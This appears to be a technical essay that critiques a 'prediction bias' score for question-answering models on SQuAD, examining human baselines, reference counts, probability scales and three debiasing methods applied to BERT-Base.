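On a question with two acceptable spans, the chance of missing all k references is 1/2^k. The gap is therefore (0.40 − 0.10)/2^k, and each additional reference halves it. An annotator compared with two others would have a gap of 7.5 points, while a model that behaves identically but is compared with three references would have a gap of 3.75 points.

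Mikula and colleagues don't state how many references they used for models or for people. Their annotators' accuracies suggest that they compared each person's answer with more than one reference, though their description of comparing annotators "among each other" could also mean that they compared them in pairs, with a single reference each time. Their annotators reach 84.0% even in the worse segment for answer position. Rajpurkar and colleagues found 80.3% overall when they compared one answer with all the others, and a single reference would probably have given less than 80.3%.

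If the models did have an extra reference, the human level for answer length is too high for a fair comparison. RoBERTa-Large, a larger model from 2019, scores 10.9 against the human 13.6, but the extra reference alone could explain the difference. Its lower score is not good evidence that it handles long answers more evenly than people do. The comparison between BERT-Base and humans on word distance is more reliable, because equal references would probably make BERT-Base's gap larger relative to the human gap.

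*QuAC* describes a simple remedy, which is to leave out one reference at a time, score the model against the rest and average the results. With three references, the model is then always compared with two, as an annotator is. In the example, the model's gap would be 7.5 points, the same as the annotator's. *CoQA* (2018), another conversational dataset, uses this kind of averaging with four answers per question. The same method would work for prediction bias, since SQuAD's development answers are public.

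### Subtracting the human level

It is tempting to subtract the human level from a model's score and treat the rest as the part that difficulty can't explain. For BERT-Base and word distance, this gives 8.6 − 0.3 = 8.3 points. Each score is probably lower than the true gap behind it, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. If G is a true gap and a is the amount by which the score falls short of it, then

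model score − human level = (G_model − G_human) − (a_model − a_human)

The result is too low if the model's score falls further below its gap than the human level does, and too high if the reverse is true. Suppose a model's accuracies are 97% and 91% and the annotators' are 87% and 81%. Both have a gap of 6 points, so the model has no excess over people. But sampling error is smaller near 100%, so the allowance for it is 3.2 points for the model and 5.0 for the annotators. This leaves scores of 2.8 and 1.0, and the model appears to have an excess of 1.9 points (calculated before rounding). Taking the lowest of three human scores would increase this error.

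A better method is to measure the excess directly. Because the model and the annotators answer the same questions, a researcher can draw one set of questions from each segment, calculate both gaps from those questions, and subtract them. Repeating this many times gives an interval for the excess. Its lower end is a valid lower bound if the references are equal and the threshold was fixed beforehand.

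The published figures allow a rough version of this calculation. For word distance, BERT-Base's estimated raw gap is 8.8 points larger than the annotators'. The 95% margin is about 3 points, using the real segment sizes and treating the model's errors and the annotators' errors as independent. BERT-Base's excess is therefore probably at least 5 or 6 points, before any correction for the threshold search and the choice of annotator. For answer length, the estimated excess is −1 point with a margin of about 2.5, so these figures show no clear difference between BERT-Base and the annotators.

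## Do annotators' mistakes measure how hard a question is?

The human level is a good baseline for difficulty only if annotators miss more answers in a segment because its questions are harder. But exact match counts an annotator's answer as wrong whenever it differs from the references, and it can differ for reasons other than difficulty. The annotator may have read carelessly or had a different idea of where an answer should end. The question may have more than one good answer, or the reference itself may be wrong.

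These causes matter much only if they are more common in one segment than in the other, because the human baseline is the difference in annotators' accuracy between the two segments. Suppose annotators would get 90% right in one segment and 80% in the other, but inattention makes them get a random tenth of the questions wrong. Their accuracies fall to 81% and 72%, but the difference shrinks only from 10 points to 9.

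If a cause of annotators' mistakes affects some questions more than others, the baseline should include it only if it would also affect a model that uses no shortcut. Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers would lower such a model's score, so they belong in the baseline even though they aren't difficulty in the usual sense. Careless reading affects only the annotators. An unfamiliar convention about where answers end also affects mainly the annotators, because a model trained on SQuAD has seen tens of thousands of examples of it.

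### Where mismatches come from

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of SQuAD's development questions and judged 6.1% ambiguous, meaning that they disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or that the question had no unique answer. One was about "the main goal of criminal punishment", but the passage mentions only "a major goal". Miller and colleagues later labeled their own sample of 192 SQuAD questions using the same categories and judged 1.6% ambiguous. Some of the difference may be chance, since the percentages represent about 12 questions compared with 3, but the two teams probably also had different standards for ambiguity.

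Disagreements about where an answer ends affect models as well as people. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018) sorted 100 wrong answers from each of several models. Some were longer or shorter than the reference, and some were actually correct but included or omitted a word such as a unit of measurement.

Annotators can be more careless on some questions than on others. For *SyllabusQA* (2024), a dataset of questions about university course syllabi, an independent expert checked the annotators' answers and found that only 77% contained all the important information. The causes included annotators' slips, ambiguous syllabi and ambiguous answers. Annotators also overlooked more in longer syllabi. If one segment of a dataset had longer passages, this tendency would widen the human gap, even though a model might have no trouble with the extra length.

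Wrong reference answers can be spread very unevenly across a dataset. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. Of the virology questions checked, 57% contained errors, and 33% had a wrong official answer. A comparison between virology and another subject would therefore reflect the quality of the answer key as well as the difficulty of the questions.

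Annotators' mistakes seem to matter less for data like SQuAD. When Miller and colleagues built a new test set the same way as SQuAD, they inspected 1,894 questions on which the crowdworkers had not all agreed. They removed 85 questions and discarded answers to 444. Models' F1 rose by only 0.86 points on average after this cleaning. On a second set, made from product reviews, it fell by 0.09. These averages don't rule out a larger effect in a small segment of the data.

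### Disagreement that more care does not remove

Much of the research on why annotators disagree uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) that disagreements often persist when researchers collect more ratings or show raters more of the surrounding text. If the disagreements were only careless mistakes, more ratings should reveal a clear majority.

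Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to measure the different causes separately. Their basic model is

log-odds of an error = difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + momentary noise

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They applied it to 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020 to study how human opinions vary. Four annotators had labeled each pair and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

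This design allows an error to be defined as either a departure from the consensus label or a label that the annotator later rejected. Departures from consensus depended mostly on the item, with a standard deviation in log-odds of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. Later rejections depended mostly on the annotator, with standard deviations of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus but only 0.68 times the odds of a later rejection. The ninefold increase is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves. Four annotators are also too few to estimate differences between people precisely. Still, annotators often disagreed about a pair without later deciding that they had been wrong.

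Readers can disagree on a question that isn't hard, because each may quickly find a different good answer. In that case, a large human gap would show that one segment has more questions with several defensible answers, though those questions needn't demand more skill.

The share of annotator disagreement caused by error probably depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated or compared chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than 25% of those cases to pure annotation error. Judging chatbot responses is more subjective than identifying the year a church was built, so error may account for a larger share of the disagreement in SQuAD. No comparable breakdown exists for SQuAD's annotators, who gave no explanations and answered each question once.

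### Practised readers on unfamiliar text

Miller and colleagues ran an early test of the human baseline, using whole datasets instead of segments. They made four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They reused SQuAD's interface, instructions and worker requirements, and adjusted the original pay for inflation, so the sets differ mainly in their source text. They tested more than 100 models that other teams had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. After their 500 practice questions, the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

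| Source of the new questions | Average drop in models' F1 | Drop in the researchers' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On SQuAD, XLNet was the best of these models and tied with the researchers at 95.1% F1. On the Amazon questions, XLNet scored 81.7% and the researchers scored 92.1%. If ambiguous questions or bad reference answers had caused the models' drop, the researchers' scores should have fallen about as much.

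Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets had more questions of the kinds that models often get wrong. They took each model's F1 on each type of answer in SQuAD and calculated what its overall F1 would be with the new set's mix of types. For Reddit, this predicts a drop of only 2 to 3 points, while the actual drop was 14.0. The same calculation predicts a drop of 1.9 points when questions are grouped by how much their grammar differs from the passage's, and almost no drop when they are grouped by the kind of reasoning required.

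The comparison shows that the drop is specific to the models, but not that they used shortcuts, so a separate argument has to connect the drop to a spurious feature. A model could do worse than people on reviews because the vocabulary and style are new to it. Most of these models had learned to answer questions only from Wikipedia passages, whereas the researchers had presumably read many product reviews.

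The experiment also shows how much human scores depend on who the annotators are. On SQuAD's development set, the researchers scored 95.1% F1 and the original crowdworkers scored 90.5%. Some of this 4.6-point gap may come from the researchers' practice, and some from comparing the crowdworkers' answers with one fewer reference answer.

Miller and colleagues then divided the questions by how many crowdworkers had given identical answers, which they treat as a rough guide to both difficulty and ambiguity. Models' scores fell less on the new sets when the crowdworkers agreed. This fits the idea that disagreement marks difficult questions, but it could also result from conventions about where answers end. A model that learned these conventions from Wikipedia may apply them badly to a Reddit post, and it would lose the most points on questions whose answers could end in several places. Agreement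 is therefore useful for sorting questions, but it doesn't explain why some are harder for a model.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

Even when a human gap comes from difficulty, comparing it with a model's gap requires choosing a scale. On the Amazon questions, a version of BiDAF fell from 77.2% to 56.2% F1, or 21.0 points, and BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT-Base, fell from 92.7% to 80.8%, or 11.9 points. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that BERT-Large is much less sensitive to the change of text, because it started only 7.3 points below a perfect score, and a question has to be quite hard before a strong model misses it.

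The probit scale adjusts for this by stretching differences near 0% and 100%. It replaces each percentage with the point on a standard normal curve with that percentage of the area to its left. On this scale, BiDAF drops by 0.59 and BERT-Large by 0.58. A straight line relating all the models' SQuAD and Amazon scores also fits better after the conversion, explaining 94% of the variance instead of 89%. The new text seems to have affected weak and strong models about equally, although the weak ones lost more percentage points.

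The same difference in difficulty can also produce different accuracy gaps for people of different ability. In a simple model of test-taking, the log-odds of a correct answer are a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose one group of questions is harder than another by 1.2 log-odds for everyone. A person who gets 70% of the easier questions right will get 41% of the harder ones, a gap of 29 points, while a person who gets 97% of the easier ones right will get 91% of the harder ones, a gap of 6 points. The two people differ only in ability, but anyone who subtracted one gap from the other would wrongly conclude that the weaker person has 23 points of extra bias.

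This can change the conclusions drawn from prediction bias. Mikula and colleagues report only the score and the accuracy on the worse segment, so the better-segment accuracies in the table below are reconstructions. These rely on a normal approximation with 800 questions per resample and on the assumption that both reported human figures come from the same annotator.

| | Better segment (reconstructed) | Worse segment | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
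|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, RoBERTa-Large | 93.6% | 78.1% | 15.5 | 1.41 |
| Answer length, annotators | 88.8% | 69.8% | 19.0 | 1.23 |
| Word distance, BERT-Base | 84.9% | 70.7% | 14.2 | 0.85 |
| Word distance, RoBERTa-Large | 91.7% | 82.4% | 9.3 | 0.86 |
| Word distance, annotators | 86.5% | 81.1% | 5.4 | 0.40 |

The annotators' error rate is 11.2% on short answers and 30.2% on long ones, while RoBERTa-Large's is 6.4% and 21.9%. The gap in percentage points is larger for the annotators, but RoBERTa-Large has the larger gap in log-odds and the larger relative increase, with an error rate 3.4 times as high on long answers as on short ones, compared with 2.7 times for the annotators.

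The reversal is not firmly established, because the difference of 0.18 in log-odds is barely larger than its 95% margin of about 0.16. That margin is based on the real segment sizes and on treating the model's and the annotators' errors as independent. Random variation in the bootstrap adds some further uncertainty. It is safer to conclude that these figures don't show whether RoBERTa-Large handles long answers more or less evenly than people do.

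The result for word distance is more robust. BERT-Base's gap is 2.6 times the annotators' gap in points and about twice as large in log-odds. The comparison between the two models, however, depends on the scale. RoBERTa-Large's gap is about 5 points smaller than BERT-Base's, but the two are practically equal in log-odds. RoBERTa-Large may just be better at all the questions, while distance affects it as much as it affects BERT-Base.

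Log-odds also reduce the problem of unequal references. In the earlier example of questions with two acceptable spans, adding a third reference halved the errors in both segments. This halved the gap in points, from 7.5 to 3.75, but only reduced the gap in log-odds from 1.47 to 1.42. Real references won't help both segments equally, but the distortion should usually be smaller in log-odds than in points.

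Which scale is better depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how many mistakes would disappear if one segment were as easy as the other needs percentage points. Log-odds are better for comparing answerers with different overall accuracy, as long as difficulty shifts everyone's log-odds by about the same amount. Three annotators per question are too few to check this assumption well, whereas educational tests can use thousands of examinees. Publishing the accuracy on both segments would let readers calculate the gap on either scale.

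### Shortcuts that people share

Another objection is that people also take shortcuts. If annotators rely on the same spurious feature as a model, that reliance contributes to their gap, and treating the gap as difficulty hides the model's reliance on the feature.

Experiments on logical reasoning show how this could happen. People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people who are told that all students read and that some people who read also write essays accept the conclusion that some students write essays. Far fewer accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors, though the two arguments are equally invalid.

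In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written problems of this kind to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Models also tended to miss the same problems as people, even among problems of the same type. On an easier task about the relative sizes of things, the researchers found no significant effect of believability on accuracy in either people or models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists later studies that found similar effects in other kinds of argument. The models tested in 2022 are now old, but the results for people matter most for a human baseline.

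The problems in these experiments have the same logical form whether or not the conclusion is believable, so people's lower accuracy when belief and logic conflict comes from relying on belief, not from harder logic. Suppose people score 90% when belief and logic agree and 65% when they conflict, while a model scores 90% and 60%. Subtracting the human gap of 25 points from the model's gap of 30 leaves an excess of 5. The other 25 points would count as natural difficulty, even though belief causes the model's whole gap.

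Something similar could happen in reading comprehension. At SQuAD's recommended speed, annotators had 24 seconds per question, and an annotator in a hurry might look for the question's words in the passage and choose a likely answer nearby. Chew and colleagues warn that annotators may agree because they share a heuristic, such as giving too much weight to words that two sentences have in common.

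Shared shortcuts can also make the human gap too small. For example, the answer to the question about the city Tesla moved to is Prague, but Gospić is closer to his name. If one of three annotators skims the passage and picks Gospić, the mismatch with the other two adds to the human gap for distant answers. If all three pick Gospić, their answers match and count as correct, so the human gap doesn't change and a model that answers Prague is marked wrong.

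It is hard to find evidence that annotators don't share a shortcut. In Chew and colleagues' data, word overlap between two sentences made no detectable difference to how often annotators departed from the consensus. But the consensus came from the same annotators, so a habit they all shared would not have appeared as error.

The human baseline can be defended as a way to measure a model's excess over people rather than its distance from an ideal reader. Someone deciding whether a model can replace human readers may care little about a weakness that both have. This use of the baseline is reasonable, but finding no excess then shows only that the model is about as uneven as people are. That could be because both find the questions hard or because both use the same shortcut. Calling the human gap natural difficulty, as Mikula and colleagues do, requires the further assumption that their annotators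 did not rely on the feature.

More careful annotators won't necessarily have a smaller gap. Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. People do better when the rule is realistic, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it is about arbitrary letters and numbers. Participants who took the longest were more accurate, mainly on the realistic rules, so the gap in their accuracy between the two versions was larger.

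### Collecting a better human baseline

A human baseline can vary greatly with the conditions under which people answer. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either both before and after the image or only after it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people who only glimpsed the image, but only 6 scored higher than people who read the question first and had unlimited time.

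The gap between groups of questions also changed, which matters more for a baseline of difficulty. After a glimpse, people got 66.5% right on Winoground, a benchmark about matching captions to images, and 48.0% on V\*, which asks about small details in large images. With unlimited time and the question in advance, they got 87.5% and 60.6%. The gap grew from 18.5 points to 26.9, partly because people who had only a glimpse were guessing on V\*, where each question had two options.

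Some human errors had little to do with how hard a question was for a model. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models that process the image and question together answered correctly, but no more than 2 in 5 people did under any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that small objects in large images may be impossible to make out on a screen of fixed size.

Reports rarely contain enough information to identify such problems. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind, and 52 had no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring, and reporting how long people had, how many answered each question and how well they agreed.

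Tedeschi and colleagues similarly recommend, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, that benchmark creators train annotators properly, pay them better, describe who they are and publish their individual answers. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should also report the number of participants and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

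Researchers agree less about who should take part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Miller and colleagues instead used graduate students and postdocs who had practised on the dataset. For a model trained on SQuAD, practised readers are the closer match, because both have learned what SQuAD's answers look like. A general-purpose chatbot given only a short instruction is more like the original crowdworkers, so a fair baseline for it might include their uncertainty about where an answer should end.

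## What have these scores shown about question-answering models?

Mikula and colleagues used prediction bias in three experiments, comparing different models on SQuAD, copies of one model trained on different datasets, and copies of BERT-Base trained with methods meant to remove one spurious feature at a time. In 2025, Štefánik and colleagues applied a variant of the score to ten models, in what seems to be the only later study to use the score. All these models are several years old, so the results are mainly useful for seeing how the score behaves and how training affects it.

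### Seven models on SQuAD

Five of the seven models, including BERT-Base, were fine-tuned (given their final training) on SQuAD alone. RoBERTa-Base is about the size of BERT-Base but was trained on much more text, and RoBERTa-Large is a bigger version of it. ELECTRA-Base had a different kind of initial training. T5-Large writes its answer instead of selecting a span from the passage. The other two models, T0 and Flan-T5-Large, were trained on many tasks at once and not fine-tuned further. SQuAD was one of Flan-T5's more than 1,800 tasks, but T0 was not trained on it.

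| Model | Answer length | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Entity matches | Shared words | Average of all seven features | Average without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| BERT-Base | 12.5 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 11.6 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
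| T5-Large | 12.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Annotators | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The two features missing from the table, answer position and subject position, never score above 1.0. The last column gives the averages recalculated without answer length. Answer length makes up a large part of every average, and the annotators score higher on it than most of the models, so the recalculated averages better show how models differ from people.

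Mikula and colleagues conclude that more training text and larger models both seem to lower prediction bias. They report a largest reduction of 1.2 points and attribute it to RoBERTa-Large's size. But that figure compares RoBERTa-Large with BERT-Base, which was also trained on less text. Compared with RoBERTa-Base, the reduction is 0.7 points.

Some of that reduction may also come from higher accuracy. In log-odds, the reconstructed gap for word distance is between 0.80 and 0.96 for all five models fine-tuned on SQuAD, about 0.6 for T0 and Flan-T5, and 0.40 for the annotators. By this measure, word distance affects the five fine-tuned models similarly, whatever their size.

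The choice of scale matters less when comparing T5-Large with Flan-T5-Large, because their accuracy is similar (they average 83.7% and 84.1% on the worse segments). Flan-T5 scores lower on word distance (1.9 versus 4.7), keyword similarity and entity matches. The two score the same on shared words, and Flan-T5 scores slightly higher on answer length. This suggests that training on a wide range of tasks reduces some of these gaps, though the two models differ in other ways and each result comes from a single model.

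T0 also had wide training, but it has the highest average score. It was not trained on SQuAD, so it could not learn how much of a phrase SQuAD's answers usually include, and the resulting mismatches would lower its exact-match results most on long answers. This could explain its score of 16.7 for answer length, but it wouldn't obviously explain its scores of 4 to 6 for keyword similarity, entity matches and shared words. T0 does better than all five fine-tuned models on word distance, where training on SQuAD might teach a shortcut.

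### How many errors does a score represent?

A score is a difference in percentage points on one segment, so the number of errors it represents also depends on the segment's size. BERT-Base's score for word distance is 8.6, and 1,651 questions have answers far from the question's words, which gives about 142 errors (0.086 × 1,651). That is about 7% of the roughly 2,008 errors that a model with 81% exact match makes on SQuAD's 10,570 development questions.

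| Feature | BERT-Base's score | Questions in the worse segment | Errors | Share of 2,008 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 | 3,124 | 390 | 19% |
| Word distance | 8.6 | 1,651 | 142 | 7% |
| Entity matches | 2.5 | 5,006 | 125 | 6% |
| Shared words | 1.0 | 3,281 | 33 | 2% |
| Keyword similarity | 2.6 | 954 | 25 | 1% |
| Subject position | 1.0 | 1,672 | 17 | 1% |

Keyword similarity and entity matches have almost the same score, but entity matches account for five times as many errors. A developer who wanted to remove as many errors as possible would therefore not rank the features by score alone. The features' shares of errors can't be added together, because the same question can be in several of the worse segments.

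The calculation assumes that BERT-Base would have been equally accurate on far and near questions if distance had made no difference. If the far questions are also harder for other reasons, 7% overestimates the share of errors that distance causes. The score also subtracts an allowance for sampling error, which lowers the estimate. Without that allowance, the estimated raw gap of 14.2 points would give 234 errors, or 12%. Subtracting the annotators' raw gap of 5.4 points leaves 145 errors, which happens to be close to the original figure.

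The 81% comes from the copy of BERT-Base that Štefánik and colleagues trained, because the 2024 results don't include overall accuracy. A model a point or two more accurate would make fewer errors, which would bring the share closer to 8%. The calculation also counts only wrong answers, so the 7% leaves out any near questions that BERT-Base answered correctly by looking beside the question's words.

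### Training on other datasets

In the second experiment, Mikula and colleagues trained four copies of RoBERTa-Large, each on a different dataset, and scored them all on SQuAD. The training datasets included AdversarialQA, whose questions were written by people to make an existing model answer incorrectly, Natural Questions, which comes from real search queries, and TriviaQA, which comes from trivia quizzes.

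| Training data | Answer length | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Entity matches | Average of all seven features | Average without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| AdversarialQA | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 3.4 |

Every feature with a positive score for models trained on SQuAD also has a positive score for models trained on at least one other dataset. Mikula and colleagues take this as evidence that question-answering datasets share shortcuts.

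Most of TriviaQA's average of 9.0 comes from answer length. This copy's accuracy is about 70% on short answers, estimated with the normal approximation, but only 21.3% on long ones. TriviaQA's answers are mostly short names, so the model probably learned to return only a few words. This resembles a shortcut learned from the training data, and the gap is too large for a change of scale to remove.

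The evidence for a shared word-distance shortcut is weaker. The next table shows the reconstructed accuracies behind those scores, with each gap expressed in three ways.

| | Near answers (reconstructed) | Far answers | Gap in points | Relative drop | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on SQuAD | 91.7% | 82.4% | 9.3 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Trained on AdversarialQA | 86.9% | 80.1% | 6.8 | 8% | 0.50 |
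| Trained on Natural Questions | 81.0% | 71.6% | 9.4 | 12% | 0.53 |
| Trained on TriviaQA | 64.2% | 52.2% | 12.0 | 19% | 0.50 |
| Annotators | 86.5% | 81.1% | 5.4 | 6% | 0.40 |

Training on TriviaQA gives the largest gap in points or as a relative drop. Training on SQuAD gives the largest gap in log-odds, where the other three are about equal and only slightly above the annotators. Log-odds may understate the bias of the model trained on TriviaQA. If that model misses many answers only because it formats them differently, those misses would bring both accuracies closer to 50% and shrink the gap in log-odds. So for word distance, the claim that TriviaQA strengthens every bias found in SQuAD depends on how one measures the gap.

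AdversarialQA is the most consistent case, with a smaller word-distance gap than SQuAD on all three scales. This supports the idea that questions written to fool a model can discourage shortcuts. But the copy of the model trained on AdversarialQA is also less accurate than the copy trained on SQuAD on the worse segment for every feature. On far answers, it scores 80.1%, compared with 82.4% for the SQuAD copy. Its gap between near and far answers is smaller mostly because it is less accurate on near ones.

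### Three ways to debias BERT-Base

In the third experiment, Mikula and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on BERT-Base, the most biased of the fine-tuned models. They applied each method to one feature at a time, leaving out answer position because BERT-Base already scored zero on it. This produced 18 debiased models.

The simplest method is resampling, called ReSam. It splits the training data with the same heuristic and threshold as the score, then repeats questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. For word distance, the training data would then contain as many far answers as near ones.

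LearnedMixin comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. It first needs a bias-only model, which is a weak model that can answer only by using the shortcut. The main model then trains as one half of a pair. If p is the probability that the main model gives to a possible answer and b is the probability from the bias-only model, the pair's probability is proportional to

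p × b^g

where g is a weight of zero or more that the main model learns to set for each question. Suppose that there are two possible answers, the main model gives each 50%, and g is 1. If the bias-only model gives the right answer 90%, the pair does too. The training loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is only 0.11, so the main model has little reason to change. If the bias-only model gives the right answer 10%, the loss is 2.30, and the main model has to learn some other way to find it. At test time the main model works alone.

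The main model can still learn the shortcut if it sets g to zero. Clark and colleagues found that this sometimes happened, so they added a penalty that discourages the bias-only model's contribution from being uniform. They chose the penalty's strength using their test sets, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

Confidence regularisation is the method of Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. They wanted to avoid LearnedMixin's cost in ordinary accuracy. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, one version of LearnedMixin lowered BERT-Base from 84.3% to 80.5%, while their method reached 84.6%. They train a teacher model normally and then train a second model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a process called distillation. Before the second step, they make the teacher less confident on questions that the shortcut answers well. If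 β is the bias-only model's probability for the right answer, each teacher probability p becomes

p^(1−β) / (the sum of the same expression over all possible answers)

With β = 0 the teacher's probabilities don't change, and as β approaches 1 all answers become equally likely. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 95% and 5%, β = 0.9 lowers the 95% to 57%, while β = 0.1 lowers it only to 93%.

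The original bias-only models used simple features such as shared words. To cover six features with one method, Mikula and colleagues instead started with an untrained copy of BERT-Base for each feature and trained it on the better segment. These models answered 18% to 59% of the questions correctly on the better segment and 4% to 19% on the worse one. They may have learned more than the shortcut, since a model that reads only near answers can also learn something about reading. They were also often nearly certain of their answers, so the researchers had to compress their probabilities. The appendix gives the upper limits as 0.2 for LearnedMixin and 0.1 for confidence regularisation in one place, but as 0.8 and 0.9 in another. If 0.1 is correct, confidence regularisation barely altered the teacher's probabilities and was close to ordinary distillation.

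Each cell below gives the debiased model's score for the feature it was meant to address, with its accuracy on the worse segment in brackets.

| Feature | No debiasing | ReSam | LearnedMixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 (69.0%) | 6.9 (69.8%) | 0.9 (70.4%) | 11.2 (70.9%) |
| Word distance | 8.6 (70.7%) | 6.7 (69.2%) | 9.3 (69.9%) | 9.7 (71.6%) |
| Keyword similarity | 2.6 (75.4%) | 2.0 (73.6%) | 0.0 (72.3%) | 2.4 (76.4%) |
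| Entity matches | 2.5 (78.6%) | 1.6 (79.4%) | 0.0 (75.6%) | 2.4 (79.5%) |
| Shared words | 1.0 (77.5%) | 0.2 (76.9%) | 1.2 (71.5%) | 1.9 (78.8%) |
| Subject position | 1.0 (79.2%) | 0.0 (77.4%) | 2.7 (69.8%) | 0.2 (79.1%) |
| Average | 4.7 (75.1%) | 2.9 (74.4%) | 2.3 (71.6%) | 4.6 (76.1%) |
| Average without answer length | 3.1 (76.3%) | 2.1 (75.3%) | 2.6 (71.8%) | 3.3 (77.1%) |

Mikula and colleagues describe LearnedMixin as the most effective method on average, but its lead depends on including answer length, a feature on which BERT-Base was already below the human level and had no excess to remove. Without answer length, ReSam has the lowest average and LearnedMixin comes second. LearnedMixin also loses 4.5 points of accuracy on the remaining worse segments, while ReSam loses 1.0.

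None of the three methods brings the score for word distance close to the annotators' score, and this is the feature where the gap between models and people is largest. ReSam lowers the score by 1.9, and the other two methods raise it. ReSam is the only method that lowers the score for all six features, but for four of them it also lowers accuracy on the worse segment. Most of its improvement therefore comes from lower accuracy on the easier questions.

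Confidence regularisation has the opposite pattern. It raises accuracy on five of the six worse segments and hardly changes the average score. For word distance, accuracy rises on both kinds of question, from 70.7% to 71.6% on far answers and from about 84.9% to 86.8% on near answers, but the larger gain on near answers raises prediction bias by 1.1 points. A developer would probably still prefer this model to the ReSam model, which has a lower bias score but answers fewer of the far questions correctly.

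Debiasing a model against one feature can also change its scores for others. LearnedMixin removed the bias on entity matches but raised the word-distance score by 3.8 points. Confidence regularisation aimed at subject position lowered the keyword-similarity score by 2.6 points, while the version aimed at keyword similarity lowered it by only 0.2. Some of these changes are probably noise, because each model was trained only once and the bootstrap alone can move the difference between two scores by about 0.7 points.

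### Do OOD scores improve when the bias falls?

Mikula and colleagues also tested the 18 debiased models on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Confidence regularisation aimed at word distance raised average F1 on the three datasets by 2.8 points, although it also raised the bias by 1.1. When aimed at shared words, it raised F1 by 1.5 and the bias by 0.9. Conversely, LearnedMixin lowered the answer-length bias score by 11.6, but F1 on Natural Questions dropped by 19.7.

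Across all 18 models, the two changes have little connection. The bias fell for 13 models, and average OOD performance rose for 7 of them. It rose for 5 models, and OOD performance rose for 2 of those. The method matters much more than the change in bias:

| Method | Models with lower bias | Models with higher average OOD F1 | Average change in OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSam | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | −0.5 |
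| LearnedMixin | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | +2.3 |

OOD scores can rise without a fall in bias, possibly because the other datasets reward the same shortcuts, as the researchers suggest. A simpler explanation is that the segments are too small for a change in bias to affect overall accuracy much. Even if BERT-Base's word-distance score fell from 8.6 points to zero, the model would make only 142 fewer errors on 10,570 questions, which would raise overall accuracy by 1.3 points. A reduction of 1.9 points would raise it by 0.3. A training method's other effects on a model can easily hide changes of this size, unless far answers are much more common in the other dataset.

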